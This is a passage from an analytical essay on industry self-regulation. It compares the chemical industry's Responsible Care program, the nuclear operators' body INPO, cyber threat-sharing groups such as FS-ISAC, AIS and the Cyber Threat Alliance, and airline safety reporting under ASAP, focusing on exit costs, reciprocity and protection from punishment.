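| Measure | Change since 2017 |
|---|---|
| Greenhouse gas intensity | −14% |
| Energy intensity | −5% |
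| Sulfur oxide intensity | −39% |
| Nitrogen oxide intensity | −15% |
| Hazardous air pollutants | −6% |
| Employee injury and illness rate | −26% |
| Most serious class of process safety events | −24% |
| Distribution incidents | −26% |

The environmental figures track members over time without comparing them with other companies, so they can't show what the program contributed. A switch from coal to natural gas, for example, would reduce sulfur emissions with or without Responsible Care. Four of the five figures also measure emissions or energy use relative to output, which can fall while the total rises. The reduction in hazardous air pollutants averages less than 1 percent a year, much slower than the 4 percent a year that Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found across the industry in the 1990s. However, they used a different measure, and companies have probably already made the easiest cuts.

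Not every safety measure is improving steadily. A year earlier, the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Safety and Security By The Numbers 2025* (2025) reported that distribution incidents had fallen 35 percent since 2017. Unless the association revised its data, the change from 35 to 26 percent means that incidents rose by about 14 percent in a year.

On injuries, the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care® Companies Deliver Third Consecutive Year of Record-Low Employee Safety Rate* (2026) describes members as five times safer than manufacturing overall and three times safer than the chemical business overall. But it doesn't adjust for company size or type of work, and large companies may have had better safety records before they joined. Raw comparisons can also understate members' safety. In the accident study, members looked worse until Finger and Gamper-Rabindran corrected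 for self-selection.

The association also reports more than 2,000 outside audits since 2004. Nearly 1,200 plants are subject to auditing, so that is only about two audits per plant in more than 20 years. Infrequent audits can still deter cheating if failing one has serious consequences, but the association's figures don't include how many members failed or what happened to them.

### Why the program lasted

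Responsible Care has survived in the United States for almost four decades, and the American Chemistry Council still has more than 150 member companies. Barnett and King's study of share prices suggests the program lasted partly because it protected companies from the effects of each other's accidents.

Before Bhopal, an average accident at one chemical company cost others in the same part of the industry about 0.3 percent of their share value within five days. The loss was about 1.1 percent between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, and negligible after the program began. Fading memories of Bhopal do not seem to explain the change, because the time since the disaster explained little when Barnett and King added it to their analysis.

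Better communication could have produced this benefit even if members' plants were no cleaner. Members helped each other respond to emergencies, and the plant tours reassured some visitors. After touring an Exxon plant, one city manager said he no longer had the same fears, although he still expected accidents. People who already know about a plant's risks may be less alarmed when something goes wrong and less likely to conclude that the whole industry is dangerous.

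This doesn't fully explain why companies stayed, because Barnett and King found that non-members gained as much protection as members. One likely reason is that a company can't leave Responsible Care without also leaving the trade association, which is the industry's main lobbying group. The program is also useful in lobbying. Charlotte Bertrand, an ACC official, cited it in testimony to the House science committee as evidence of members' commitment to health and safety. Large chemical companies may also press their suppliers to take part, but Barnett and King found only anecdotes to support this.

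The industry still worries about its shared reputation. In an interview published by Chemycal, a regulatory news service, the American Chemistry Council's chief executive said that an incident at any chemical company, member or not, "gives us a black eye". This concern gives members a reason to keep supporting Responsible Care, whether or not it reduces pollution.

Barnett and King suggest that weak enforcement may have been necessary to attract members. Stricter penalties might have made the program more effective, but they would have given the worst polluters a reason to leave. Responsible Care kept its members for decades, and it may have prevented some accidents, but there is no good evidence that it reduced their pollution.

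## The cost of leaving for nuclear plant operators

An exit cost is what a company loses by leaving an arrangement, whereas a penalty for cheating falls on a company that stays but breaks its promises. An exit cost can be much larger than the benefit that first attracted the company. For example, insurance matters little to a company that has only a reactor design, but a utility that loses the insurance on a running plant may have to shut it down.

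Leaving can cost a company:

- insurance, if insurers refuse to cover non-members or charge them more
- market access, if customers or suppliers deal only with members
- reputation, if the public or other companies suspect that it left to hide something
- lighter regulation, if the government inspects non-members more strictly

Owners of US nuclear plants could face several of these costs if they left the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which utilities set up after the Three Mile Island accident. Every company that the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has licensed to build or operate a commercial reactor has kept its INPO membership, according to INPO's chapter of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the first in-depth account of how nuclear safety changed after the accident, presents INPO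 as a surprising success for "communitarian" regulation, in which an industry holds its own members to shared standards.

### How INPO evaluates a plant

INPO is a non-profit body with about 305 permanent employees and a budget of about $110 million a year, mostly from members' dues. Utilities also lend it staff for up to two years and send hundreds of other employees on its shorter visits, so many of the evaluators work at similar plants themselves. An evaluation has five steps:

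1. Plants send INPO operating data every month and report equipment failures and other events. An INPO employee who follows about six plants looks for signs of decline.
2. A team visits each plant about every two years. Full reviews by 18 to 25 experts alternate with visits by smaller teams, whose size depends on how well the plant is doing.
3. The team watches people work, including control room operators handling simulated emergencies. It compares what it sees with INPO's written standards, which often go beyond the law.
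4. INPO presents the results to the utility's chief executive, with a score from 1 to 5. A 1 is excellent, and a 5 means that the plant's safety margin is "substantially reduced".
5. The utility commits to corrections, and INPO checks later whether it has made them.

These evaluators therefore observe the work itself, whereas Responsible Care's auditors mainly check management systems. If a utility doesn't respond, INPO's chief executive takes the matter to the utility's chief executive and then to its board. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the utility's membership, but INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) says this had never been necessary.

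### Private scores and the industry's insurer

INPO began scoring plants after a 1983 workshop where it gave chief executives indicators of each plant's performance. It shares a plant's score privately with the utility's chief executive, but the executives also discuss the evaluations together at a mandatory meeting. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) argues that INPO works because of the executives' involvement and its critical private reviews, rather than federal authority, costly penalties or public embarrassment. The chairman of American Electric Power told the publication that he always knew what was going on at his company's two reactors, but knew less about two of its coal-fired units.

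Members may not circulate INPO's reports outside their companies. INPO argues that plant staff would be less frank if outsiders could misuse what they said. Scores sometimes get out. Bradshaw (2021), a union representative, told his union's members that the Nine Mile Point plant in New York had an INPO score of 2.

One outsider that does see INPO's evaluation reports is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by the utilities it covers. The utilities have instructed INPO to give NEIL the reports, which NEIL checks for problems that could affect whether it can insure a plant. The results also affect members' premiums. A higher premium penalizes a utility for running a plant badly while it remains a member, but a utility that lost its membership would have difficulty getting insurance at all. Federal rules require reactor owners to have insurance, or equivalent funds,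 to clean up after an accident, so losing membership could threaten a utility's ability to operate.

INPO predicted in 2007 that suspension would limit a utility's ability to get insurance, but this has not been tested. The penalty may be too severe for INPO to impose, because its board consists mainly of the heads of member utilities, who would have to put another utility's business at risk. The absence of suspensions could mean that the threat works or that INPO is reluctant to carry it out.

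### The regulator behind INPO

The NRC inspects plants for compliance with federal law and can order them to shut down. INPO has no such power, but it must make sure the NRC learns of any violation that a utility is legally required to report. The NRC also uses operating data that INPO collects, and it accepts training programs accredited through INPO as meeting federal requirements. A utility that left INPO would presumably have to show the NRC in some other way that its training meets those requirements.

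INPO also covers areas where the NRC is weak. Understanding Society's *Organizational factors and nuclear power plant safety* (2022) argues that management plays a key role in nuclear accidents and that the NRC is poorly prepared to evaluate it. In the NRC's panel discussion *Shaping a Resilient and Innovative Future for Nuclear Safety* (2026), Michael King, the agency's executive director for operations, said that INPO had sometimes noticed a plant's performance slipping before the NRC did, while the plant still met every legal requirement.

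With this division of labor, the NRC could leave too much to INPO. A congressional office raised this concern in 1991 and asked GAO, Congress's auditing agency, to examine whether the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own oversight.

### Peach Bottom

In December 1984, INPO's evaluators found that performance was declining at the Philadelphia Electric Company's Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and they told the company's top two executives. A year later they gave the plant a 5, the lowest score. INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to the chief executive that standards at the plant were "unacceptably low". Senior NRC officials also raised concerns with the chief executive in 1986. The plant's score improved to 4 that autumn.

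Pate later described these events in a letter to the company's board, which the company's president forwarded to the NRC (Austin, 1988). According to Pate, the company hired six General Electric engineers in late 1986 to make the control room more professional, but the operators resented them. The engineers complained to its managers without success, then reported the operators to the NRC. On March 31, 1987, after reports of operators sleeping on duty, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) explains that the agency no longer had reasonable assurance that the company would run the plant safely.

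The company interviewed staff about what had happened, and INPO had to press for access to the records. Witnesses described operators playing video games and fighting with rubber bands in the control room. They also alleged that everyone in the room had once been asleep at the same time.

INPO then put pressure on the company's board. Pate told a board committee in August 1987 that the company's approach to running its reactors hadn't fundamentally changed. In September, INPO rated the plant a 5 again. On January 11, 1988, Pate wrote to the committee that the company had removed operators and managers at the plant from their jobs but seemed to have held nobody at headquarters accountable. He enclosed copies for every director and asked the company to send the letter to the NRC, NEIL and the plant's co-owners.

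Austin sent it to the NRC on January 29. In his covering letter, he wrote that senior management accepted full responsibility and was looking outside the company for someone to lead the reorganization of its nuclear operations. He resigned on February 3, after INPO's criticisms had become public, according to Three Mile Island Alert, a campaign group.

INPO's letter probably contributed to his departure, but the company was under other pressure too. The plant had been shut for ten months, and the group cites a report that this had cost the company $58 million. The NRC was also still investigating. In August 1988 it imposed a $1.25 million fine, the largest in its history, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988).

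INPO's private criticism had failed for more than two years before the shutdown, even though INPO gave the plant the lowest possible score and told the chief executive directly. INPO identified the problem early, but it was the NRC that stopped the plant, which is hard to reconcile with Claims Journal's view that INPO doesn't depend on federal authority. The cost of leaving INPO played little visible part. The company remained a member throughout, and Pate's letter didn't threaten to suspend it, although sending the letter to NEIL could have affected the company's insurance.

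### How much of the improvement is due to INPO?

US nuclear plants have become much more reliable since INPO's founding. In the early 1980s, a typical plant produced 63 percent of the electricity it could have produced at full power, and its reactor shut down automatically six times a year. By 2007, INPO reported a median output above 91 percent and no automatic shutdowns in a typical year. Workers' radiation doses and accident rates had each fallen to about a seventh of their earlier level. The NRC placed 90 of 95 US reactors in its top performance category for 2025 (Nuclear News, *2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors*, 2026).

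INPO may deserve some of the credit. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) describes 1998 research from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that modeled INPO's effects and found that its work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at maximum output. But every US operator belonged to INPO, so researchers can't compare members with non-members as they did in the chemical industry.

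Plants improved for other reasons too. The NRC tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and utilities replaced worn equipment such as steam generators. Reliability also pays for itself. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. In an interview with Gallier (2026), *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*, he said that the utilities' own staff deserved most of the credit.

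Fewer shutdowns remove some of the events that could lead to a serious accident, but they don't prove that one has become less likely. INPO's scores would be a more direct measure of safety, but they are secret, so outsiders can't check whether the scores are accurate or how quickly low-scoring plants improve, and most of the published evidence about INPO's work comes from INPO.

### Exit costs, shared fate or a strong regulator

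The commission that investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill considered INPO as a model for offshore drilling. According to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*, the commission argued that an industry's reputation, and perhaps its survival, depends on its worst performers. It also noted that both industries need the government's permission to operate, and that a government agency can't match companies' technical knowledge. The commission called self-policing "an important supplement to government oversight", as quoted in Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*. On this account, the cost of leaving matters less than the companies' shared fate, which gives them a reason to cooperate, and the regulator, which makes sure that they can't ignore safety.

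Companies developing new kinds of reactors help to separate these explanations, because they share the industry's fate but have never joined INPO and so have no exit cost. Camacho found in April 2026 that only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot program for new reactors, Natura Resources, had joined INPO's program for suppliers. Shared fate evidently isn't always enough to make companies join.

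An adviser to Aalo Atomics, another company in the pilot, told Camacho that it was too early to commit to INPO's framework without knowing how the NRC would oversee very small commercial reactors. Other newcomers are more willing. INPO's supplier program includes 11 reactor vendors, and Oklo, also in the pilot, hopes to join. Many newcomers are years away from generating electricity, so more may sign up when they need insurance and trained operators.

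Meanwhile, the NRC is reducing its own inspections. Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) reports that the agency eliminated five inspection procedures and moved their most important requirements into others. In 2025 it had told inspectors to examine the minimum number of samples for each procedure. NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) justifies the cuts with decades of data showing high performance. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, has credited INPO with part of that performance and told Camacho that INPO's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

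The cuts could weaken INPO if its influence depends on a strong regulator. At Peach Bottom, the company resisted INPO's criticism until the NRC closed the plant. A utility that expects less from the NRC may find INPO easier to ignore. INPO's chief executive, Robert Willard, said on the same panel as King that a strong, independent regulator benefits the industry. He also said INPO now tells the NRC much more about plant performance than it did 13 years ago, which may partly make up for fewer inspections.

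The evidence suggests that the cost of leaving helps explain why INPO has kept its members, but not why plants became safer. Close evaluation and the NRC's power to shut a plant are more likely causes of whatever improvement INPO has brought about.

### Conditions that other industries lack

Few industries have a single mutual insurer that sees every member's safety reports. Where there are many insurers, a company that leaves a safety program can look for one that doesn't ask about membership. Insurers also need a reliable way to judge risk before they can price it, and NEIL gets much of the information it needs from INPO's evaluations.

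Nuclear utilities also had little reason to keep safety lessons from each other, because most of them originally sold electricity in separate areas. Some now compete, but INPO reports that they still share information, and its rules forbid members to use that information for commercial advantage. Competition may therefore be a bigger obstacle to starting such an arrangement than to keeping one going. Place told Gallier that INPO was drawing up confidentiality agreements with some reactor developers, which want to protect their designs.

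### High exit costs without enough checking

High exit costs don't keep standards up if nobody checks that members meet them, as the early years of Responsible Care suggest. INPO's system is much stricter, but it has had gaps too. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a deep cavity into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The corrosion had developed over several years, although the plant's owner was an INPO member and the plant was evaluated regularly.

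INPO blamed the incident partly on weaknesses in the plant's safety culture. It told all plants to study the case with their managers and to assess how seriously they took safety. In 2003 it also began sending specialists to plants with similar reactors to look for leaks and corrosion. The cost of leaving INPO was already high, and raising it would not have helped find other leaks.

An arrangement that is hard to leave can also last even if it serves its members badly. Devanney, a critic of nuclear regulation, argues that INPO is a monopoly controlled by large utilities, which have little reason to welcome new competitors. He describes it as bloated and obsessed with paperwork, and says a plant's dues are about as high as its liability insurance premium. Members may think the evaluations are worth the money, but the fact that they stay is weak evidence of this, because they could lose their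 insurance if they left.

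## Reciprocity in cyber threat sharing

Reciprocity means that members who contribute get something in return that non-contributors do not. Groups that exchange warnings of cyber attacks are a good test of it because members give and receive the same thing, information. A typical contribution is a threat indicator, a technical trace of an attack such as the internet address of a hacker's server or the digital fingerprint of a malicious file. Copying an indicator takes almost no effort, so a group can pass it to members that have never shared one.

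Suppose a bank reports a hacker's server to a threat-sharing group. If internet providers then block the server, everyone online is safer, including companies outside the group. Economists call this a public good, because nobody can be excluded from it. If the group sends the server's address to all its members, the address is a membership benefit, which a company can get by joining, even if it never shares anything. The address is a reciprocal benefit only if the group withholds it from members that don't share.

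What a company gains by sharing depends on whether the group gives indicators to all members or only to contributors. Suppose a company values the group's indicators at 8 and would spend 5 on preparing its own. If all members receive the indicators, the company gains 8 by staying silent and only 3 by sharing. If only contributors receive them, it gains 3 by sharing and nothing by staying silent, so it shares. A company that values the indicators at only 4 would leave the contributor-only group but stay in the open one without sharing. Requiring contributions should therefore produce smaller groups whose members share more.

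### How an ISAC works

Most Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs) don't require contributions. The one for the financial sector, FS-ISAC, had more than 7,000 members in 38 countries when Daniel (2018), in *Defending Against Cyber Threats*, called it the "gold standard" for such bodies. FS-ISAC's *Operating Rules* set out how it handles a warning:

1. A member notices a phishing campaign, an intrusion or an unpublished software flaw and sends FS-ISAC the details. It marks them with a color that limits who may see them. If it chooses no color, recipients may show them only to staff and contractors who need them.
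2. FS-ISAC's software confirms who sent the report, extracts the indicators and compares them with earlier reports and commercial data. Analysts then assess the submission.
3. FS-ISAC sends an alert to other members, without naming the source unless the source agrees.
4. Members read the alert or load the indicators straight into their security software. They also get longer analyses, a private chat service and regular calls about current threats.

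Regulators can't use these channels, except for authorized staff with a specific need, such as protecting the regulator's own systems. FS-ISAC passes a member's information to governments only with that member's permission.

FS-ISAC charges members dues based on their exposure to cyber risk, judged partly by their assets and revenue. The health sector's ISAC, H-ISAC, also charges by size. Its fees in an older table range from $1,200 for the smallest non-profit organizations to $60,000 for companies with revenue above $20 billion, with the same benefits for all.

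Dues pay for analysts and computers, but they don't give members a reason to report attacks. At FS-ISAC, access depends mainly on a company's type and membership level, and submissions are voluntary at every level. Contributors get a small advantage, because FS-ISAC considers how much people have shared when it chooses members for the committees that set the industry's threat level.

Within FS-ISAC, the eight largest US banks also have their own group, which analyzes risks to the whole financial system. Daniel noted that smaller institutions lag far behind these banks in cybersecurity. The large banks may find it easier to share with each other because each can expect something useful in return.

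Expecting help in return seems to matter. In *To share or not to share*, Mermoud, Keupp and colleagues (2019) surveyed 262 of the 424 members of Switzerland's national ISAC, where sharing is voluntary. Members who expected help in return shared information more often and commented more often on other members' warnings. Those who found sharing laborious did less of both. Expecting a better reputation in the group made no measurable difference.

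The survey can't show that expecting help causes people to share, because people who share a lot may receive more help and so come to expect it. The Swiss members arrange their own meetings, where they exchange the most detailed information face to face. They can refuse to meet a colleague who never shares anything in return. An automated system that sends the same data to everyone removes this informal penalty.

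### Automated Indicator Sharing

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), runs a system of this kind called Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS). It is free for participants and began in 2016 under the same 2015 law that protects companies from lawsuits over sharing threat information.

Participants' computers send indicators to AIS in a standard format. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2022) explains that software flags possible personal data, which analysts remove if it isn't directly related to the threat. AIS then distributes the indicators through separate collections, including one for federal agencies and a public one for all participants.

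Reciprocity in AIS is weak. A company can receive the whole public collection without submitting anything. CISA also conceals who supplied each indicator, so a company that contributes a lot doesn't gain a reputation for it.

The participant and indicator counts in the table come from the DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025). The indicator counts include defensive measures, such as instructions for blocking an attack.

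| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Indicators shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 45 | 223 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 10.3 million |

Total participation in AIS fell from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022, and the number of indicators fell by 93 percent. But most of the drop in participation came a year before most of the drop in indicators. In 2021 AIS lost half its participants, while the number of indicators fell by only 18 percent. In 2022 the number of participants fell by just 15, while indicators fell by 92 percent.

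The 2022 collapse happened mainly because one federal agency, which had shared about 9 million indicators, stopped taking part. According to The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report*, the agency had unspecified security concerns about transferring information from its own system to AIS.

The recovery in 2024 was just as concentrated. A private cybersecurity platform joined that March and began passing on indicators from its customers. It supplied 89 percent of the public collection and 83 percent of the federal one. Without it, the public collection would have held roughly 545,000 indicators, only slightly more than the 514,000 in 2023. The total of 10.3 million is the sum of the collections, so it probably counts many indicators twice.

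At its busiest, AIS had hundreds of participants but got most of its indicators from one of them. This is consistent with free riding, although many of the participants that didn't share indicators may have had nothing useful to offer. Some federal agencies told CISA that they couldn't yet produce indicators of value to others.

Poor data is one of several reasons the DHS Office of Inspector General gives for the problems with AIS. In interviews for its 2022 report, agencies and companies complained that most indicators came with too little context to act on. An internet address is hard to use if the recipient doesn't know what the attacker did from it or which industries they targeted. The office blamed the limited functions of AIS, a shortage of staff and outside factors, and had reported the same problems two years earlier.

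CISA later added a score that shows its opinion of each indicator, so participants can filter out doubtful ones. But by 2025 participants still had trouble finding the indicators relevant to their industry, and many security products didn't fully support the latest version of the format AIS uses.

The inspector general's other main criticism is that CISA didn't do enough to recruit and keep participants. It had no strategy for doing so and stopped promoting AIS in May 2022 without explanation. One major organization found out about AIS only through its own research. The lack of a strategy may have contributed to the decline, but the pause in outreach can't explain the departures of 2021, which came before it.

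Since AIS was free, participants that left probably thought the data wasn't worth the trouble of using it. Weak reciprocity may be one reason the data was poor. Adding context to indicators takes work, but contributors that do it receive the same indicators as those that don't. Some federal agencies were reluctant to spend resources preparing their information for outsiders, which fits this explanation. However, rewarding contributors more might not have kept the agency that left over security concerns, and it wouldn't have fixed the technical problems.

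For the 2025 report, the DHS Office of Inspector General asked 135 AIS participants for feedback and heard from 10, all private organizations. They found AIS useful, but satisfied participants may have been more likely to reply. The system costs about $1 million a month to run. CISA told the inspector general that it had no near-term plans to close AIS and would finish weighing its costs and benefits by June 30, 2026.

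### The Multi-State ISAC without federal money

AIS is free but gives contributors no special return. The Multi-State ISAC (MS-ISAC), which the non-profit Center for Internet Security runs for state and local governments, was also free for about two decades. Federal money allowed it to offer free membership, which included threat alerts and help after an attack. It has since started charging, which shows how many members will pay for a service that used to be free.

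The federal government withdrew its support for the MS-ISAC in 2025, and the funding ran out that September. At that point the MS-ISAC had 18,574 members, including every state and territory. Eight months later it had 5,618, about 70 percent fewer, according to Cybersecurity Dive. It had lost more than half of the states and territories and over 10,000 local bodies, such as counties, school districts and police departments.

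In *A Milestone Moment for the MS-ISAC Community*, Kizzee (2026), an executive at the center, treats passing 5,000 members under the new fees as proof of the service's value. But 2,895 of the 5,618 members are local governments that didn't decide to pay; fifteen states bought memberships covering them. Only about 2,700 local bodies joined separately, roughly one in seven of the former local members. Some of the covered governments might have paid if their state hadn't.

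One explanation for the losses is that most members never valued the service much. Joining had been free, so a long membership list was weak evidence of demand. Kentucky left after reviewing its own cybersecurity programs and concluding that membership wasn't "an effective return on investment". Some members evidently did value the service little, because when the center began removing local governments that had neither paid nor canceled, it started with those that made little use of its services.

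The other explanation is that members valued the service but couldn't afford it. Washington State left because of a budget deficit, and nearly 500 local bodies lost access as a result. Several states had already passed their annual budgets when the fees arrived. Connecticut found the money but wasn't sure it could do so again, and Virginia was negotiating a smaller agreement. An official at the National Association of Counties told Cybersecurity Dive that even the larger counties might struggle, because they have more demands on their money.

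Subsidies have helped some of the poorest members. Route Fifty's *'It's not over'* reported in February 2026 that governments with annual budgets below $25 million could apply for a free first year. A few months later the MS-ISAC had 1,592 members of this size, but only 254 received free or discounted membership. Being small didn't by itself force a government out, since more than 1,300 stayed without a subsidy from the center, although their states may have paid for some of them.

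The center also made it harder to tell how much governments valued the service when it announced MS-ISAC Connect, a free program that would let any government meet its peers and see the data the center produces. A government that can get the data for free may refuse to pay for a service it uses and values. The center was still working out the details in February, and Cybersecurity Dive later reported that organizations lose access to threat data when they leave.

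Each explanation probably holds for some members. Lack of money and short notice seem to explain why several states left or cut back, since they described budget problems rather than dissatisfaction. For thousands of local governments, the evidence doesn't show whether they didn't want the service or couldn't fit it into that year's budget. Many states began a new budget year on July 1, 2026. If members returned after that date, that would suggest timing was a large part of the problem.

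A local government may be worth subsidizing with public money even if it values the service at less than the fee. An attack on a small town's water system can affect people elsewhere, and other towns can learn from an attempted attack on one town. The town has little reason to pay for benefits that go to others.

By the time the MS-ISAC's membership had fallen by 70 percent, its three sources of data had shrunk only slightly. It collects information from about 400,000 devices, nearly 1,100 intrusion sensors, and thousands of users of a service that blocks harmful websites. The center's chief executive, John Gilligan, said the threat information was as good as before. As with AIS, most of the departing members may have contributed little. But the center had only just begun to remove non-payers, so it could still lose more data.

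Leaving also had milder consequences than leaving the nuclear industry's safety body. Insurers consider ISAC membership when they assess a local government, so a government that leaves may pay more for cyber insurance, but nearly 13,000 members left anyway.

### Groups that require contributions

The Cyber Threat Alliance is a non-profit through which cybersecurity companies exchange threat information. Four competitors, Fortinet, McAfee, Palo Alto Networks and Symantec, started it informally in 2014, and it became a formal organization in 2017. Although it is private, it is a useful comparison with AIS because it requires every member to share.

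Computerworld Australia's *Cyber Threat Alliance says it’s good to share* (2017) describes the original rule, which required each member to earn at least 10,000 points a day. A new indicator was worth 5 points, and each piece of context, such as the attacker's likely identity or the targeted industry, added 10. A company could meet the minimum with 2,000 new indicators and no context, or with 286 that each came with three pieces of context. The rule therefore rewarded members for sharing context, which AIS users found lacking.

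Jenkins (2022), in *Threat intelligence Sharing in Practice*, explains that members above the minimum contribution receive all the shared data. The alliance had once planned to give more access to members that contributed more, according to The Hans India (2017). The alliance also labels each submission with the name of the company that sent it. Members can see who supplied a bad indicator, which gives each of them a reason to be careful.

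The scoring system also makes cheating easy to detect. A company that submits nothing to the alliance earns no points, whereas a chemical company can hide poor safety practices from its trade association. Palo Alto Networks' *We Can't Do It Alone* (2023) notes that the alliance allows neither free riders nor "pay-to-play", so a company cannot pay instead of sharing. In an earlier post, Palo Alto Networks argued that uneven sharing causes resentment and weakens the shared pool of information.

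The alliance has grown despite the rule, from 12 contributing members in 2017 to 32 companies by 2021 (Daniel, 2021, in *Homeland Cybersecurity*). It has since passed its ninth anniversary, according to Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team. Members shared nearly 300 million indicators between February 2017 and Jenkins's talk in 2022. AIS, with several times as many participants, shared about 33 million from 2017 to the end of 2022.

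This comparison exaggerates the effect of the rule. The alliance's members are security companies that collect threat data as part of their business, while AIS also serves agencies and businesses that collect very little. The ISAO Standards Organization reports that the alliance looks for members that already have such data. These companies would probably have shared more than the average AIS participant under any rule. The number of indicators is also a poor measure of protection, since a company can have millions of them and still miss an attack.

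Some of the alliance's clearest successes came from people talking to each other. During the 2017 WannaCry attack, which spread malicious software around the world, members' analysts compared notes and realized that none had seen the software arrive by email, so they could stop searching for the emails. Palo Alto Networks estimates that working together saved each member 24 to 48 hours of analysis. The points system didn't directly produce this insight, but members may have been more willing to talk because they knew everyone contributed.

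A minimum also leaves members free to keep their most valuable information. Jenkins acknowledges that no member shares everything. Some customers don't allow security companies to share malicious files found on their networks, and some members share an indicator only after seeing it at several customers, to protect the victims' identities. A company could in principle meet its daily target with routine data while holding back a discovery that gave it an advantage over its rivals. The alliance reviews the quality of submissions, but it can't easily judge what a member withholds.

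The rule would be hard to apply in most ISACs because, as Jenkins points out, most organizations can't produce or use technical threat data. A small hospital or town would fail the alliance's daily minimum, even though it may need other members' warnings more than a security company does. An ISAC could instead require something these members can do, such as hosting a sensor or reporting any serious attack. The MS-ISAC already uses sensors that let a town with no security specialists contribute data.

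## Protection from punishment in airline safety reporting

A member that benefits from sharing data may still not report its own mistakes. A pilot who drifts below an assigned altitude may break a federal rule without anyone else noticing. If the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) punished every pilot who admitted this, few would, and nobody would learn that a confusing chart, for example, kept causing the same error.

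Enforcement protection is a regulator's promise not to punish a company or employee for what they report voluntarily. In the earlier model of a company's choices, it lowers the legal cost that only honest participants bear. It doesn't protect against lawsuits, as a liability shield would. The FAA's promise didn't bind the court in a case that followed the 2006 crash of a Comair jet in Kentucky. A federal judge upheld an order to release the airline's confidential safety reports because Congress had never passed a law protecting them, according to AeroSafety World's *Rebuilding ASAP* (2009).

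### Mistakes, crimes and amnesty

American Airlines started the first Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) in 1994. To set one up, an airline and the FAA sign a memorandum with the union for a group of employees, such as pilots or mechanics. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA Is Not Realizing the Full Benefits* (2009), an audit by the watchdog of the Department of Transportation (DOT), the FAA's parent department, describes how a program handled a report:

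1. The employee reports the event to the airline's ASAP manager, within 24 hours.
2. A committee from the airline, the union and the FAA decides whether to accept the report. The members must agree, but the FAA's representative has the final word on an apparent violation if they can't.
3. The committee recommends a correction, such as more training.
4. The FAA closes the case. It takes no action if the report is the only evidence. If other evidence exists, it sends a warning notice or a letter of correction.

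ASAP offers less protection than an amnesty, which would forgive the act itself. A pilot may still have to retrain, and the committee must reject reports that involve apparent crimes, drug or alcohol abuse, deliberate falsification or "intentional disregard for safety". The FAA's guidance gave the examples of a first officer who claimed to have finished a pre-flight inspection but had not checked the top of the wing for ice, and a mechanic who knowingly used an unauthorized lubricant to avoid a delay.

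The FAA never defined "intentional disregard", and the term's meaning became important after a death in El Paso, Texas. On January 16, 2006, a contract mechanic died while looking for an oil leak as two pilots ran an engine test at the gate. The pilots asked for ASAP protection within a day. The committee, whose FAA representative had once flown for the same airline, accepted their report. The pilots received letters of warning, while the FAA's investigators recommended a $55,000 penalty against the airline. Another FAA inspector complained that the pilots had intentionally disregarded safety.

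The inspector general wanted the FAA to exclude accidents from ASAP because investigators learn about them anyway. The FAA refused, arguing that employees might be more candid in an ASAP report than in an interview with investigators. The inspector general has the better argument about incentives. Protection is worth giving for information the regulator would otherwise miss, and no airline could have hidden this death.

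Many participants misunderstood the promise too. In the FAA's review for 2005, half of the respondents said people saw ASAP as an amnesty program. The share was 16 percent in 2006 and 25 percent in 2007, although the 2006 survey had only 12 participants.

### The lapses of 2006 to 2009

Pilots can face punishment from their airline as well as from the FAA. The airline can suspend or dismiss them, and disputes over this power shut down the pilots' reporting programs at four airlines. Delta's ended in December 2006, and those at American, Comair and US Airways lapsed in late 2008.

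At Delta, the union objected when the airline gave extra flying tests to pilots who had filed reports. Delta's managers told the inspector general that the union wanted a "hands-off" policy, without even an interview. American and its union disagreed about whether the airline could discipline a pilot if it had learned of the event from another source. The union accused American of disciplining captains for inadvertent lapses, according to NBC DFW.

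Labor politics probably made these disputes harder to settle. Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Regrets American Airlines' Safety Program Demise* (2008) notes that American's program ended during contract negotiations. The FAA's acting administrator urged both sides to separate safety from labor issues.

The programs were also easy to end. Each needed renewal every two years, and the airline, the union and the FAA all had to agree. William Voss, head of the non-profit Flight Safety Foundation, said the FAA was still treating a 14-year-old program as an experiment. A manager at American Airlines thought the problems probably wouldn't have arisen without the renewal rule. But Rory Kay, safety chairman of the Air Line Pilots Association, wanted to keep some form of renewal because the programs relied on trust, which new people had to rebuild.

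Kay's argument explains why a union would want to be able to leave, but under the rule a dispute about discipline could stop reporting by every pilot at an airline. Pilots also lost little by leaving ASAP. They gave up the FAA's protection, but they didn't need it for mistakes that nobody else had seen, as long as they kept quiet about them.

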